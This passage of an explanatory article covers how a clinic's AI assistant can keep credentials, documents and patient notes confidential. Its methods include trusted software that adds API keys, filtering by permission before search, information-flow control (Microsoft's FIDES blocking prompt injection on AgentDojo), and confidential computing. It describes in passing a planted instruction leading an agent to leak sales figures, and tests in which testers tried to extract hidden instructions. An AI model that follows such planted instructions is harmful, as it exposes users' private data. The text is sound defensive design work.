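The strongest guarantee requires software outside the model to keep the text from reaching the model. This is fairly simple for credentials. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a product of their own company, Corvic AI. The model names a connection, and trusted software adds the key to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address that belongs to that connection.

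All 16 of their security checks passed. A request to GitHub worked, but the code that the agent ran could not find the key in its settings, in the files they checked or in its own request. The key also didn't reach any of the other web services they tried. This was a small test by an interested party. The design is a better reason for confidence, because a model can't disclose a key it never receives. The model can still misuse the access the key gives, so the clinic's booking tool needs its own check on the login.

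For documents, the application can check permissions before the search. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, a search for user u should cover only

Dᵤ = {d ∈ D : u ∈ R(d)}

Documents outside Dᵤ then can't affect which passages reach the model. But if the search first picks the ten closest documents from the whole store and then removes the forbidden ones, a user who gets three results could infer that seven hidden documents matched the question. The user's identity also has to come from the login, not from the model.

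Separate stores for each tenant make a forgotten filter less dangerous, because a search of one clinic's store cannot return another clinic's documents. The separation also has to cover caches, saved memories and fine-tuned weights.

Permission checks aren't enough for an agent that may read private text and also send messages. Information-flow control adds a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer his emails. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who may not see them yet. Once the agent has read both, the people who may receive anything it writes are

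{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore stops the agent from replying to Marco without Alex's approval. The same restriction would apply if a planted instruction had led the model to try to send the figures.

FIDES, Microsoft's system of this kind, also labels data as trusted or untrusted and can keep it in variables that the main model doesn't read. A second model without tools can give fixed-format answers to questions about a variable. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy can allow it where it would block free text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that FIDES with suitable policies stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's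 o1. With the checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

The guarantee covers the data that the agent passes to its tools, but not timing. Someone who can see which tools the agent used, and in what order, may still learn something. Costa and colleagues treat the system prompt and tool descriptions as public and don't check replies to the user. FIDES therefore protects a user's data from outsiders but doesn't hide the operator's prompt from the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise assumes that the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy.

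The guarantee also depends on correct labels. The experimental version of FIDES that Microsoft released to developers in May 2026 treated data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If the clinic forgot to label its notes tool, the agent could send a patient's notes to anyone without breaking a policy.

### Confidential computing

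Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted in a computer's memory and isolated from the rest of the machine while a program uses it. The hardware can also give the customer a signed statement of which program is running. The clinic could use this to protect patients' notes from the company that owns the servers, or from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine.

The hardware doesn't protect the notes from the person asking. The model inside the protected area still reads the context as ordinary text, and the program sends the reply to whoever asked. If the application fetches the wrong patient's notes, the hardware won't stop the reply from revealing them.

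The protection also depends on which programs handle the text before and after the model does. The intruder at NEAR AI could have watched live requests even in the service's confidential mode. A buyer should ask where the provider decrypts the text and whether the signed statement covers every program that reads the decrypted text.

### Promises the clinic can defend

The clinic can now write a promise for each item on its list, but each promise is true only after the clinic has made the change in the last column.

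| Item | Promise | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, opening hours, emergency advice | "We publish these instructions." | The published text matches the live prompt |
| Rule about specialist waiting times | "We publish this rule and the reason for it." | The clinic has rewritten the rule so that it can defend it |
| Nurses' screening questions | "We tell the assistant not to disclose the full list. Ten hired testers failed to extract it in December 2026. Users can still learn the questions it asks them." | The test report supports the sentence, and the clinic repeats the test after each change |
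| Booking-system key | "The assistant's model never receives the key." | The booking software adds the key, and recorded requests to the model don't contain it |
| Policies written for patients | "These are public." | The files contain no comments meant for staff |
| Internal policies, such as fee waivers | "The assistant can't search these when a patient is logged in." | The permission check runs before the search, and staff decide on waivers |
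| Patient notes | "When you ask a question, the assistant can fetch your notes and nobody else's. Our model provider also processes them." | The search, tools, memory and caches all use the identity from the login |
| Doctors' private remarks | "The patients' assistant has no access to remarks that doctors have marked as private." | The clinic stores the remarks separately, and doctors mark them |
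| Past chats | "We did not train the current model on patients' chats." | The clinic has replaced the model it fine-tuned on them |

The confidentiality guarantee is weakest for the screening questions because the assistant has to use them with strangers. If the clinic can't accept that, it has to remove them from the assistant and have a nurse ask them.

The promise about past chats requires the most work, because the clinic has to start again from the original model and delete its copies of the old weights. If it still wants to learn from the chats, it could train with differential privacy and make a narrower promise: "We trained the model on past chats with a method that limits the influence of any one patient, at an ε of 3 for all of that patient's chats together." An ε of 3 allows one patient's chats to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 20. The clinic should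 tell patients this too, since few of them will know what ε means.

The clinic also keeps embeddings of the notes, which no patient sees. It can promise to protect them as carefully as the notes and to tell patients if someone steals them. It shouldn't describe the embeddings as anonymous, or rely on added noise unless the noise comes with a differential privacy guarantee.
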